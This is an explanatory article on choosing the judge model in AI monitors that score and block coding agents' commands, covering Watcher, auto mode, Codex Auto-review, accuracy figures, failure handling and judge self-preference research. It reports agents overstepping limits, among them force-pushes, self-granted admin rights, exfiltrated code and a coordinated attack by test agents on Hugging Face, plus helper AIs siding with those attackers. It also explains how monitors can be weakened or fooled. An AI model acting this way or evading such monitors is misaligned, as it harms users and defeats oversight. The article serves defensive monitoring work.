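# Bring-your-own-model AI monitors: which model should judge another model

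## What an AI monitor is and which part of it the customer may supply

An AI monitor is a system that uses one AI model to check the work of another. The monitored model is often an agent, which is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files and send data over a network without a person typing each step. The monitor reads what the agent proposes or has already done, scores it, and lets it pass, stops it or calls a human. Several companies now sell such monitors, and some let the customer choose the model that does the scoring, which is called "bring your own model" (BYOM). The choice matters because two models can score the same action differently, and the monitor acts on the score.

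### One command, from proposal to verdict

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clean up a project's history before a release. The agent proposes the command `git push --force origin main`, which would overwrite the team's shared copy of the project. The monitor intercepts the command before it runs and sends it to a second model, the judge model, which rates it 7 on a scale from 1 (ordinary) to 10 (catastrophic). The team has set the monitor to block anything rated 6 or above, so the push never happens. The agent receives an explanation and looks for another way to do the task.

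The scale comes from *Announcing Watcher Live*, Apollo Research's launch note for a commercial monitor of coding agents. The note gives a force-push over the default branch as one example of a 7.

The judge can weigh only what the monitor shows it, and developers disagree about what that should be. Anthropic has built a monitor called auto mode into its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the judge sees the user's messages and the agent's bare commands. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to approve an action, and it removes tool outputs because an attacker could plant instructions in them. When its engineers put both back in, the judge did worse on a test set of overeager actions. Apollo Research, by contrast, found that showing the judge more of the transcript almost always helped and that removing the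 agent's messages hurt. It removes only the tool outputs, mainly to save money and time. The two companies used different judge models, rubrics and test cases, and any of these could explain the difference.

The rubric is the written set of criteria and the scale that the judge uses to score actions. Apollo Research defines severity as the loss of control that an action would cause or reveal. An action can score high because it takes data or servers out of the user's control, or because it is evidence that the agent no longer follows the user's intent. For example, an agent that has picked up hostile instructions from a web page and is about to open a file of passwords has not leaked anything yet, but its next step probably will, and the judge has to include that risk in the score. Authorisation matters most, so a push that overwrites the main branch should score much lower if the developer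 wrote "overwrite main, I know what that does".

A monitor rarely sends every action to a single judge model, because an agent makes hundreds of tool calls in a session and each check takes time. In Apollo Research's default set-up, fixed rules decide 55% of the actions in the company's internal traffic. A small, fast model (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna) checks the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7), which makes the final decision. The monitor blocks fewer than ten in every 10,000 actions. A customer who replaces only the fast model also changes which actions reach the stronger one.

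The customer sets the threshold, which is the lowest score at which an action is blocked. A bank might block everything that scores 4 or higher. Someone building a personal website might set the threshold at 8, so the force-push in the example would still score 7 but would go through. Apollo Research advises customers never to block scores of 1 to 3, always to block 9 and 10, and to decide on the scores in between according to how much risk they will accept.

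The last part of the monitor is its response to the verdict. It may refuse the action and return its reasons to the agent, or it may ask a person. Auto mode refuses and gives reasons until the judge has refused three actions in a row or twenty in a session, then stops the agent and asks the human. Here, "monitor" means this entire chain, and "judge" means only the model inside it.

### Before the action or after it

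The review of the force-push was blocking, meaning that the judge ruled before the command ran. Trailing review happens afterwards and uses the record of what the agent did. Apollo Research's *Watcher*, a technical description of the same product, matches each type of review to a different kind of failure. Blocking review suits single actions that quickly cause damage that is hard to undo, such as publishing private data. Trailing review suits patterns that no single action reveals, such as an agent drifting off its task or claiming to have finished work it never checked.

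The timing also affects which model can serve as judge. A blocking judge has a second or two to decide while a developer waits. A trailing judge can be slower, larger and more expensive, and can read far more of the transcript. OpenAI uses a trailing judge for its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session after it ends, including the agent's private reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the same arrangement at frontier AI companies generally, with people reviewing the cases a model flags.

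### Why anyone uses AI for this

The most obvious reason to use AI as a monitor is the volume of material to read. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hard cybersecurity test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another on a hidden message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside investigators then had six days on OpenAI's premises and roughly 1,300 transcripts to read. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) puts the transcripts' combined length at about 10,000 novels, and the investigators had AI do most of the reading.

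METR (2026), the research nonprofit that led the work, described its helpers as "often-unreliable AI agents". Some took on the point of view of the agents under investigation. Albergotti reports that one failed to clearly identify the use of stolen credentials as malicious, and that a second suggested the first had been too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", meaning the other attackers' message board.

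Human reviewers have weaknesses too, even at a much smaller scale. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty prompts. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers were working in a study environment rather than on their own code, so an engineer guarding a live database may well do better. But these limitations seem unlikely to reverse the result, and the drop over a session is what one would expect of anybody who approves prompts all day.

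Sceptics would rather rely on something that is not AI. Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* reports the views of the technology blogger Simon Willison, who points out that a misbehaving agent may suspect that another model is watching and try to fool it. He prefers detailed logs of what an agent does, which ordinary software can process, and faults both OpenAI and Anthropic for monitoring their agents' network traffic too loosely. According to Inc. Russia, Avery Pennarun, the head of the networking company Tailscale, sees little new in the problem and would hold agents to the same access rules as any other network user.

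A server can refuse force-pushes to the main branch without a model to judge them, and nobody can persuade it to make an exception. Both monitors described above therefore apply fixed rules before any model. Fixed rules are not enough when the same command is proper in one session and harmful in another. Installing a software package may be what the task needs or may bring in malicious code, and a log records the installation in both cases. Whether "clean up old branches" covers deleting the team's copies depends on what the user meant, so a person or model has to read the conversation to decide.

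The July incident supports both camps. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* agrees with security practitioners that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions, and holds that known methods of control would have prevented the attack. But it denies that thirty-year-old security practice is enough for agents that keep improving. According to the public account summarised in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), monitors that read the agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was not running them during the test. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, adds that detection has lagged behind what agents can do, and that nobody can contain behaviour they cannot see. This suggests that an AI judge is best used in addition to access controls and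 logs, not in place of them.

### Four things a customer might supply

Strictly, BYOM means that the customer, not the monitoring vendor, supplies or selects the judge model. Vendors use the term more loosely in sales, so a buyer should ask which of four things the vendor is offering.

The customer might supply only an account with the model provider, through an API key that lets software call a model at the key holder's expense. According to Apollo Research, a company that runs Watcher on its own servers has to bring keys for Anthropic and Google if it wants the default judges. The customer then contracts with the model provider and pays the bill, but the vendor still picks the judge, so this alone is not BYOM.

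The main part the customer may supply is the model. If the customer replaces the default judge with another model, perhaps from a different developer than the agent's, the vendor's tests of the default no longer apply to what the customer is running.

Hosting concerns where the judge runs. A bank may insist on running the judge in its own data centre so that transcripts, which can contain source code and passwords, never leave. Hosting the rest of the monitor doesn't guarantee this, because a company can keep the monitor's database and dashboard in-house and still send each doubtful command to an outside provider for scoring, as it would with the default judges just mentioned. A company that hosts its own judge can choose only from models whose weights it can obtain.

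The customer may also supply part of the rubric. For example, a hospital might add strict rules on patient data, or a bank might add its list of approved software. Auto mode lets customers do this without letting them choose the judge. Anthropic provides the model and a fixed template, and the customer fills in slots for trusted systems, forbidden actions and exceptions. Rewriting the criteria can change the verdicts as much as changing the model, and a customer who does both at once will struggle to tell which change caused which effect.

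### Recall, false positives and calibration

Comparing judges requires cases with known answers. The table shows ten invented cases, most adapted from examples in Apollo Research's rubric. The reference severity is the score that the tester treats as correct. The first five actions are harmless, the last five are failures, and the threshold is 6.

| Proposed action | Reference severity | Judge's score | Result |
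|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test suite | 1 | 1 | runs |
| Edit a file the task names | 1 | 2 | runs |
| Install a well-known package the task needs | 2 | 2 | runs |
| Tidy some tracked files unasked | 2 | 3 | runs |
| Switch off an unreliable test in a local copy | 3 | 6 | stopped (false alarm) |
| Merge into a shared branch, skipping review | 6 | 5 | runs (missed) |
| Force-push over the main branch | 7 | 7 | stopped |
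| Grant itself lasting administrator rights | 8 | 6 | stopped |
| Destroy production data beyond recovery | 9 | 9 | stopped |
| Send the private codebase to an outsider | 10 | 10 | stopped |

Recall is the share of real failures that the monitor flags, here four out of five, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, here one in five, or 20%. Moving the threshold improves one but worsens the other. At 7, the false alarm disappears, but recall falls to 60% because the monitor also misses the attempt to gain administrator rights.

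Calibration is how closely the scores match the reference severities. In the table, they differ by 0.8 points on average. Poor calibration can make a judge miss failures even if it ranks actions correctly. A judge that scored the harmless cases correctly and every failure two points too low would still rank all ten cases in the right order, but at a threshold of 6 it would catch only three of the five failures. Someone who noticed the error could fix the problem completely by lowering the threshold to 4.

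Apollo Research reports that its default judges catch 92.9% of high-severity failures (scores of 8 to 10) and block no benign calls (scores of 1 to 3). The force-push that opened this section scored 7, so it counts towards neither figure. The reference severities come mostly from other AI models, and the company checked them against more than 100 human labels.

Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls and a miss rate of 17% on real overeager actions. The miss rate is rough because there were only 52 of those actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but then treated something the user had said as consent when it did not cover the action.

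### Three meanings of "independent"

Buyers often want an independent judge, and the word can mean three things which do not come as a package.

It can mean that the judge is not the same model as the agent. This is the easiest meaning to check, but it is a matter of degree, because a different model from the same developer may share training data and methods with the agent. Watcher's default final judge is a Claude model, so when it watches Claude Code running on Claude, the judge and the agent come from the same developer.

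It can mean that the judge makes different mistakes, which is what lets it catch failures. No product name can guarantee this. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, the auto mode judge let 116 dangerous commands through. If the humans' catches had been unrelated to the judge's, they should have stopped about 16 of those commands, but they stopped only 6. Even reviewers as different as a person and a language model tended to miss the same commands, presumably because some commands look harmless to everyone.

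Independence can also mean that whoever picks the judge has no stake in the verdict. A developer that supplies both agent and judge has a commercial reason to want few alarms, and so does an engineering manager with a deadline who chooses the model and the threshold. An auditor with no stake could still pick a judge that shares most of the agent's blind spots, and a vendor with a stake could happen to ship one that doesn't.

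## How current products let customers choose the judge model

Anthropic supplies the judge in auto mode, and customers cannot replace it. Customers can replace the judges in Watcher, but with less freedom than the phrase "bring your own models" suggests. Watcher uses several judges with different powers, so the effect of a replacement also depends on which judge is replaced.

### Two judges with different powers

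Watcher handles a proposed action in up to three stages, according to Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review*. It first checks the action against fixed rules. Each rule is a text pattern, and depending on the rule, a matching command runs, is blocked, goes to a person or goes on to the judges. Administrators can also set a whole tool to "always allow", which overrides the rules. A company that did this for its shell tool would disable any rule it had against force-pushes.

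The small first judge, called triage, can approve an action but cannot block one. If triage gives an action a low score, the action runs at once. Every other action goes to the stronger model, called the gateway, whose score can block it. The customer sets two thresholds for the gateway's score. If a company set them at 6 and 8, Watcher would ask the developer about the force-push from the earlier example, which scored 7, and would refuse any action that scored 8 or more.

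A good gateway model can't catch a harmful action that a bad triage model has already approved. On Apollo Research's own traffic, the rules settle 55% of actions and 6% reach the gateway, so triage alone approves the other 39%. If a customer installed a triage model that scored the force-push at 4, the command would run without the gateway model checking it.

The customer's thresholds also affect triage. According to Apollo Research's *Watcher Self-Host* guide to custom graders, triage approves any score below the lowest of the two gateway thresholds and a separate cutoff, which defaults to 8. A company that raises its gateway thresholds to interrupt developers less often may therefore also let triage approve more on its own.

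Watcher evaluates every tool call in Claude Code. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it evaluates only the calls for which Codex itself would ask permission, such as commands that Codex considers dangerous or that reach outside its sandbox. Watcher doesn't evaluate Codex's other calls, so a better judge model makes no difference to them.

### What Apollo Research reports for its own judges

The launch announcement gives figures for two configurations. Apollo Research measured all of them itself.

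| | Default | Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Triage model and threshold | GPT-5.6 Luna, 6 | GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 |
| Gateway model and threshold | Claude Opus 4.7, 6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6 |
| Recall on severity 8 to 10 | 92.9% | 88.4% |
| False positives on severity 1 to 3 | none | under 1% |
| Extra cost, on top of the agent's | 3–5% | 1–3% |
| Extra time | 6–8% | 8–12% |

The recall and false-positive figures come from 1,965 tool calls in 900 sessions. The company took real coding sessions and inserted failures of a chosen kind and severity. It measured cost and time on 7,500 tool calls from its own staff's coding sessions. A customer whose agents do other work, such as handling insurance claims, has less reason to expect the same results.

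The default configuration flagged every case of severity 9 or 10, so the only high-severity cases it missed were 8s. The rubric's examples of an 8 include creating an unmonitored second agent with broad permissions and making elevated access permanent. These actions may not cause immediate damage, but they make later damage harder to prevent.

For the Lite column, Apollo Research switched to a cheaper gateway model, Sonnet 4.6, and also raised the triage threshold. Recall fell by 4.5 points, which could be because Sonnet 4.6 missed failures or because triage approved actions that a gateway model would have stopped. Testing Sonnet 4.6 with the triage threshold still at 6 would show what happens when a customer changes only the gateway model.

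The default triage model has also changed since Apollo Research's announcement. The figures published then were measured with GPT-5.6 Luna, but by 1 December 2026 the *Watcher Self-Host* setup guide listed GPT-6 Luna. Even a customer who accepts every default therefore runs a slightly different combination from the one Apollo Research measured.

### What "bring your own models" means in practice

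In the announcement, Apollo Research says customers can "choose model providers or bring [their] own models" and offers to integrate self-hosted models for enterprise customers. As of 1 December 2026, its manuals for companies that run Watcher on their own servers show what those companies can change.

The customer first supplies API keys. The recommended configuration now needs keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas in August Apollo Research asked for keys for Anthropic and Google. The keys must give access to five models. GPT-6 Luna does triage, and Claude Opus 4.7 is the gateway, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a substitute when Opus 4.7 refuses to answer. GPT-6.1 Terra writes the Deep Review, a slower, trailing review of sessions in which something serious may have happened, with Claude Sonnet 5 as its substitute. The setup guide tells the installer not to continue until all five models work.

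In the setup described so far, the customer supplies the accounts and the vendor picks the judge models. The operator can also replace a monitor's model by editing a configuration file on the server, which is BYOM in the strict sense. Apollo Research's *Security* page permits this but warns that other models fall outside the tested configuration and "may impede monitor performance".

Replacing the gateway model also affects which sessions get a Deep Review. Watcher schedules one only if the gateway scored some action in the session at 7 or higher, and triage scores do not count. If a customer's gateway model gives a 6 where Opus 4.7 would give a 7, the developer may still get a question about the action, but the session may never get the second, more thorough review.

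According to Apollo Research's *Graders* page, the company writes the rubric prompts for triage and the gateway and updates them with new releases. Customers cannot replace these prompts, but they can add their own instructions, such as a ban on all calls to Amazon's cloud. Both judges receive the added text, and its wording has to raise both scores. If it raised only the gateway's score, triage could approve the forbidden call before the gateway saw it.

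Watcher customers can write the whole rubric and pick the model by building a custom grader. The manual's example gives a 10 to any change in a company's production cloud account. But a custom grader cannot block an action, because it only scores recorded sessions, and only when someone calls it through Watcher's API.

Customers had more freedom earlier in the year. In August, Apollo Research described a panel where customers could edit the prompts for both live judges and choose the model for each. They could also use a settings file to assign live blocking to particular graders. Watcher now ignores those settings. A company that had set up its own grader and didn't check it after upgrading could believe that Watcher was still judging its agents by the company's rubric when it was using the vendor's.

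The narrower arrangement makes judges easier to compare. An operator who overrides only the gateway model keeps the same rubric, so a change in the scores on the same cases mostly reflects the new model. In the August panel, it was easy to change the model and the rubric at once.

### When the judge returns no usable score

A replacement judge can score an action wrongly or return no usable score at all. One cause of a missing score is refusal. Developers build their models, and the filters around them, to refuse requests that involve harmful material. A judge has to read such material, for example a transcript in which an agent uses a stolen password or writes malicious code, so refusals are probably most likely on the transcripts that most need a judge.

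The table shows what Watcher does in the documented cases. When a grade fails, a customer-controlled setting determines what happens to the action.

| Fault | Watcher's response | What decides the action |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 refuses at the gateway | Tries Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8's score |
| Opus 4.8 refuses too, or the customer has no access to it | Grade fails | Failure setting |
| The gateway model answers in the wrong format | Grade fails | Failure setting |
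| The gateway's key is missing or its model is unavailable | Grade fails, with no switch to another model | Failure setting |
| The gateway model runs out of time | Grade fails, with no second attempt | Failure setting |
| Triage fails | Goes on to the gateway | The gateway's score |

When the judge model fails, Apollo Research's Watcher can ask the developer, deny the action or allow it, depending on its failure setting. By default, it asks through the coding agent's ordinary permission prompt. If Claude Code is running unattended in a mode that cannot show a prompt, Watcher denies the action. In Codex, developers can let OpenAI's own reviewer answer permission prompts, so the decision can pass to a judge that the customer did not choose.

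"Allow" is the risky option. Suppose a company picks it to avoid interrupting developers, then mistypes the name of its gateway model. Every grade at the gateway fails, and each failure lets an action through. After repeated failures, Watcher pauses the gateway. It also stops using triage, because under this setting every action would run regardless of its triage score. Only the fixed rules and "always deny" tool settings would still block actions. By contrast, OpenAI tells developers who build their own review step to "fail closed", or stop the action, when a review times out or is unavailable.

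When a default judge model refuses to grade a transcript, a substitute model takes over. Apollo Research documents two such switches, from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and from GPT-6.1 Terra to Sonnet 5. A customer who installs another developer's model as the gateway should assume that it has no substitute and that a refusal will end in a failed grade. The customer should also measure how often the new model refuses, preferably on transcripts of real attacks, since ordinary coding sessions may never trigger a refusal.

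Format errors are easier to predict. Watcher needs the gateway's verdict in a fixed, machine-readable layout and relies on the model's provider to enforce that layout. All of Watcher's built-in models support this, as does Claude when bought through Amazon Bedrock. If a provider ignores the required layout and the model doesn't follow it on its own, every grade fails. Triage only has to return a number, so a wider range of models can do it.

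A model can also pass set-up and fail later. In Apollo Research's example, a custom grader uses a model from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. The operator can add the model to the permitted list, and Watcher will accept the grader. But if the scoring part of the software doesn't have the OpenRouter key, the grader fails on its first call.

A broken triage model is less dangerous than a lenient one because its cases go to the gateway, but it would be expensive. On Apollo Research's traffic, the gateway would have to review 45% of all actions instead of 6%.

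When a transcript is too long for the judge model, Watcher removes the middle, marks the cut and has the judge score the rest. Models differ in how much text they can process, so a customer's replacement may lose passages that would have fit in the default model. If the removed part included the user's permission for a force-push, the judge could give that authorized action a 7. The error could go unnoticed because the dashboard would show an ordinary score and no failed grade.

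Customers can safely test for most of these faults in observe mode, where Watcher scores actions in the background without blocking them. They would still need to include some dangerous material in the test, because a week of routine work may not trigger a refusal from the judge.

### Products that divide the choice differently

Claude Code's auto mode gives customers no choice of judge. This prevents them from installing a judge that refuses every transcript or answers in the wrong format, but also from replacing one that performs badly on their work.

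Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Apollo Research describes both as built-in safety features that take the monitoring model from the same company as the agent. When the Codex reviewer denies an action, OpenAI returns its reasons to the agent and strongly instructs it not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. After three denials in a row, Codex interrupts the agent's turn. By default, after two gateway denials in a row, Watcher sends the next one to a person instead.

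The three products also show their judges different evidence. Watcher's judges see the agent's prose, which auto mode hides from its judge. OpenAI typically gives the Codex reviewer the agent's visible updates and relevant tool outputs, withholds the agent's private reasoning, and lets the reviewer make read-only checks when it lacks context. The same model could therefore do well in one product, such as Codex, and badly in another, such as Watcher.

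Companies that build their own agents on OpenAI's API choose the judge model, the rubric and the response to failures themselves, and have to test all three. OpenAI warns them that their applications do not inherit Auto-review and that they have to add their own review step. It advises giving a separate reviewer the exact action and only the context needed to judge it. The policy behind the Codex reviewer is open source and could serve as a first draft of the rubric for a different model.

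Other monitors work at a model gateway, which is software that carries a company's requests to AI models and returns the answers. (This is unrelated to Watcher's gateway stage.) Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, last updated in May 2026, describes a trial version in which language models inspect requests and responses and either block or sanitise them. For example, a guardrail might remove a patient's name from an answer and let the rest through. A judge of commands usually can't sanitise, because there is no obvious way to allow only part of a command such as a force-push.

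Watcher can also work at this point by connecting to model gateways such as LiteLLM, Portkey and Tailscale Aperture, with nothing to install on employees' laptops, according to Apollo Research's *Hand more work to AI agents, securely*. Watcher then returns a verdict and leaves the other software to act on it. A company that uses it this way has to test that a "deny" stops the action, whichever model produced the verdict.

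### What a customer gains and gives up

Privacy is the strongest reason for customers to bring their own judge. Apollo Research reports that most teams host Watcher themselves and that it receives none of their session data unless they share it. But the default judges send session content to OpenAI and Anthropic. In an earlier announcement, Apollo Research promised that with the monitoring software running locally, sensitive logs would "never leave your control". That is true only if the customer also controls where the judge runs. A bank that forbids sending source code to outside AI providers cannot use the default judges, however accurate they are.

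Existing contracts are a weaker reason to change the judge model. Apollo Research explains how a self-hosting customer can send its calls to Anthropic through its own gateway and account. The customer can then keep Opus 4.7 as the judge and still have its own billing, logging and data terms. A customer that objects to the supplier's contract should try this before replacing the judge.

Cost is usually a weak reason too. At the vendor's estimates, a company that spends $100,000 a month on coding agents would pay another $3,000 to $5,000 a month for the default monitor, or $1,000 to $3,000 for Lite. Judge models do differ in price. In one comparison, Apollo Research put the cost of a grade at $0.19 with Claude Sonnet 5 and $0.42 with Claude Opus 4.8 on a high reasoning setting. But switching judges cannot save more than the monitor costs, and a single deleted database could cost more than years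 of those savings. Cost matters more to a company that wants to send every action to an expensive judge.

Some customers want a judge from a different developer than the agent's. Apollo Research recommends mixing GPT and Claude models because it has found GPT models too suspicious and Claude models too trusting of their own reasoning, though it gives no figures for this in its technical description. Its default configuration limits the mixing, because the gateway is a Claude model even when the agent is one too. A customer who wants a gateway from a different developer has to leave the tested configuration.

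A model from a second developer could also help during an outage, but only if the customer arranges it. Watcher switches from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 after refusals, but both models come from Anthropic, so if Anthropic's service went down, the gateway would fail and the failure setting would apply.

Customers who choose their own judge model get these benefits, but they can no longer rely on the vendor's evidence of how well the monitor works. The 92.9% recall is for a particular pair of models, with thresholds that Apollo Research chose for them, and the recall of a different combination is unknown until someone measures it.

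Customers who choose their own judge also have to keep that choice up to date. Apollo Research revises its rubric with new releases and recommends particular models for it, but a customer's chosen model stays in place until the operator changes it. An upgrade could therefore pair an old judge with a new rubric that Apollo never tried on it. Watcher records which model and rubric version produced each grade, so a customer can trace a sudden rise in alarms to an upgrade. A fall in alarms is harder to interpret, because the agents may be behaving better or the judge may have started to miss problems.

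## Leniency toward a model's own output and toward other AI systems

Apollo Research advises mixing GPT and Claude models, but Watcher's default configuration can pair a model with itself. If a developer runs Claude Code on Claude Opus 4.7, one copy of the model proposes commands and another copy, at the gateway, scores them. A judge that is lenient toward its own output might score the force-push 5 instead of 7 and let it through.

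Researchers have reported this leniency for several years, but later studies found much smaller effects than the early ones. The clearest remaining case is when a model judges its own action in the same conversation where it acted, which monitor builders can avoid.

### Self-preference in news summaries

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above comparable output from others. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested for it with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Each model summarised news articles from two collections that also included human-written summaries. The researchers then showed the model two unlabelled summaries of the same article, its own and one from another source, and asked which was better. Order alone often decided the answer, so they asked each question twice with the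 order swapped. Llama 2 reversed its choice after the swap 89% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 25% of the time.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries. Better writing explains part of this. Twenty people who compared the models' summaries preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 favoured its own summaries much more strongly than the people did.

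In a second test, the model had to pick which of the two summaries it had written. GPT-4 got this right 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could distinguish its own summaries only from human-written ones.

The researchers then tested whether models that recognise their own summaries better also prefer them more. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on up to 500 examples to recognise their own summaries, and both became right more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, in a roughly linear relationship. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fitted the same line, so training in general did not seem to be the cause. The researchers also labelled the summaries with their sources, sometimes falsely. On one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own name, but on the other the labels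 made no clear difference. The researchers did not claim to have proved that recognition causes preference.

A monitor's task differs from this one because the judge scores one action at a time, with no other action for comparison. When Panickssery and colleagues showed the models single summaries, all three became worse at recognizing their own. GPT-4 almost never identified a summary as its own, even when it had written it. GPT-3.5 could not tell its own summaries from others' in this format but still showed signs of rating its own higher, which hints that something other than recognition contributed.

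### The familiarity explanation

That other cause may be predictability. A language model writes by choosing likely next words, so its own text consists largely of words it would have predicted. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to the model. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i based on the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4.

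Wataoka and colleagues argued in 2024 that judges give higher scores to low-perplexity text, and so favour their own text because it has low perplexity for them. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of how judges treat answers in different languages, lists this among the known biases of judge models. If Wataoka and colleagues are right, a judge can favour its own writing without any sign of who wrote it.

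If recognition causes the leniency, a customer should be able to avoid it by choosing any other model as the judge. If familiarity causes it, switching may not remove it, because the agent's text may be nearly as predictable to another model as to the agent, particularly if the two models were trained on similar data.

The evidence since then is mixed. Laurito and colleagues had found that language models favour text written by language models over text written by people. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines data from their experiments and detects no additional preference for text from the judge's own model. However, according to the survey of earlier work in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Pombal and colleagues (2026) found that judges working from a rubric, as a monitor's judge does, favour models of their own family. A judge from the agent's family could therefore be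 lenient even if it is not the same model.

### When the judge's own answer really is better

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. If GPT-4 writes better summaries than Llama 2, an unbiased GPT-4 judge will choose its own most of the time, and simply counting its choices would make this look like bias.

One remedy is to have outside judges score the same answers. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a Claude judge scored responses from several developers' models and rated the Claude models 0.34 points higher on a five-point scale. Two outside judges gave the Claude models a similar advantage, 0.39 points from GPT-5.2 and 0.35 from Gemini 3 Pro. After adjustment for how generously each judge scored, the Claude judge's favouritism was 0.01 points. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) similarly compares a judge's scores for its own answers with those from three outside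 models. Some bias remained in that study, and it varied with the style of the answers and with the data used in the later stages of the judge's training. Neither method can detect a preference that the outside judges share.

For tasks such as mathematics and coding, researchers can check the answers directly and look only at questions that the judge answered wrongly and another model answered correctly. A vote for the judge's own answer is then always a mistake, but not always a sign of self-preference. A judge that cannot solve a problem often cannot tell which of two solutions is right, so some of its wrong votes will be guesses that happen to favor its own answer.

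Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison. They kept the question and the rival's better answer, but replaced the judge's own poor answer with another model's poor answer. If the judge votes for the substitute just as often, authorship didn't affect its votes. On competition mathematics, for example, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of being better than the rival's, and other models' wrong answers about 34%. Only the difference of 20 percentage points counts as self-preference.

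The table shows some of their results. A negative excess means the judge was more lenient toward other models' poor answers than toward its own.

| Judge and task | Preference for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's poor answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points | 129 |
| Llama 4 Scout, reading comprehension | 35.3% | 6.5 points | 2,146 |
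| Qwen2.5 72B, competition mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |

Across 37,448 comparisons from repeats of four earlier studies, the new control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the old methods. The bias remained statistically significant in about half of the combinations of model and task. It was strongest in larger models, and the Qwen models showed it fairly consistently.

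The first row of the table comes from a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' summarisation experiment. When GPT-4's summary was the worse one, its apparent favouritism reversed. This suggests that the bias was much smaller than it looked in models that had not been trained to recognise their own text. It does not undo the fine-tuning result, because a model given that training may well come to favour its own text. The reversal is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers relied on GPT-5 to decide which summary was better.

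*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), a separate study with newer models, supports the same conclusion. Ten judges rated their own selections and those of the other models. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the largest gap between its ratings of its own selections and those of others, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After controlling for quality, the study found no significant self-preference on any of its criteria, although individual judges differed considerably.

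None of these experiments tested a judge deciding whether to block an agent's command. They give a customer little reason to reject a judge just because it might rate its own writing too highly, but the excess of around 20 points for some larger models means the concern can't be dismissed for every model and task.

### Rewording the text before the judge sees it

If a judge responds to the style of its own writing, changing that style should reduce its leniency. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this on reading-comprehension questions by replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers and chose their own wrong answers less often, and overall accuracy rose for six of the nine models tested.

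A more thorough rewrite had the opposite effect. When the judge paraphrased the rival's answer in its own style, it favoured its own wrong answers more than before. With the difference in style gone, the judge apparently chose the answer whose substance it agreed with.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four experiments, including this one, and found less bias to remove than the original method suggested. Even before the answers were reworded, two of the three judges they tested favored their own poor answers no more than another model's. The third, Llama 4 Scout, still favored its own by 6.5 points.

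Rewording also suits monitoring poorly. The judge has to see the exact command, because changing one word in `git push --force origin main` could change what it does. A monitor could reword the agent's explanations and code comments, but auto mode already goes further by hiding the agent's prose from the judge. Rewording also won't correct a judge that shares the agent's mistaken belief that the user wanted the branch overwritten.

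### The same action in a different turn

The studies so far test whether a judge favours text that it wrote. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge scores the same action differently when the conversation presents it as the judge's own, a question closer to the design of a monitor. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to score the action more favourably in that case. Because the action stays the same, its quality and style cannot explain a change in the score.

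The researchers presented actions in three ways. In the baseline, the judge received the action in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, the action appeared in an earlier turn by the model (an "assistant turn"), and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

They tested ten models by their own count (their list names eleven) from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The four main sets of cases were:

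- Code correctness. Models wrote patches for real software problems from a collection called SWE-bench and rated them. Running the projects' tests showed which patches worked.
- Code risk. The researchers planted comments in the code that invited insecure changes, kept the cases where the model had followed them, and asked for a risk score or a decision on whether to approve the patch.
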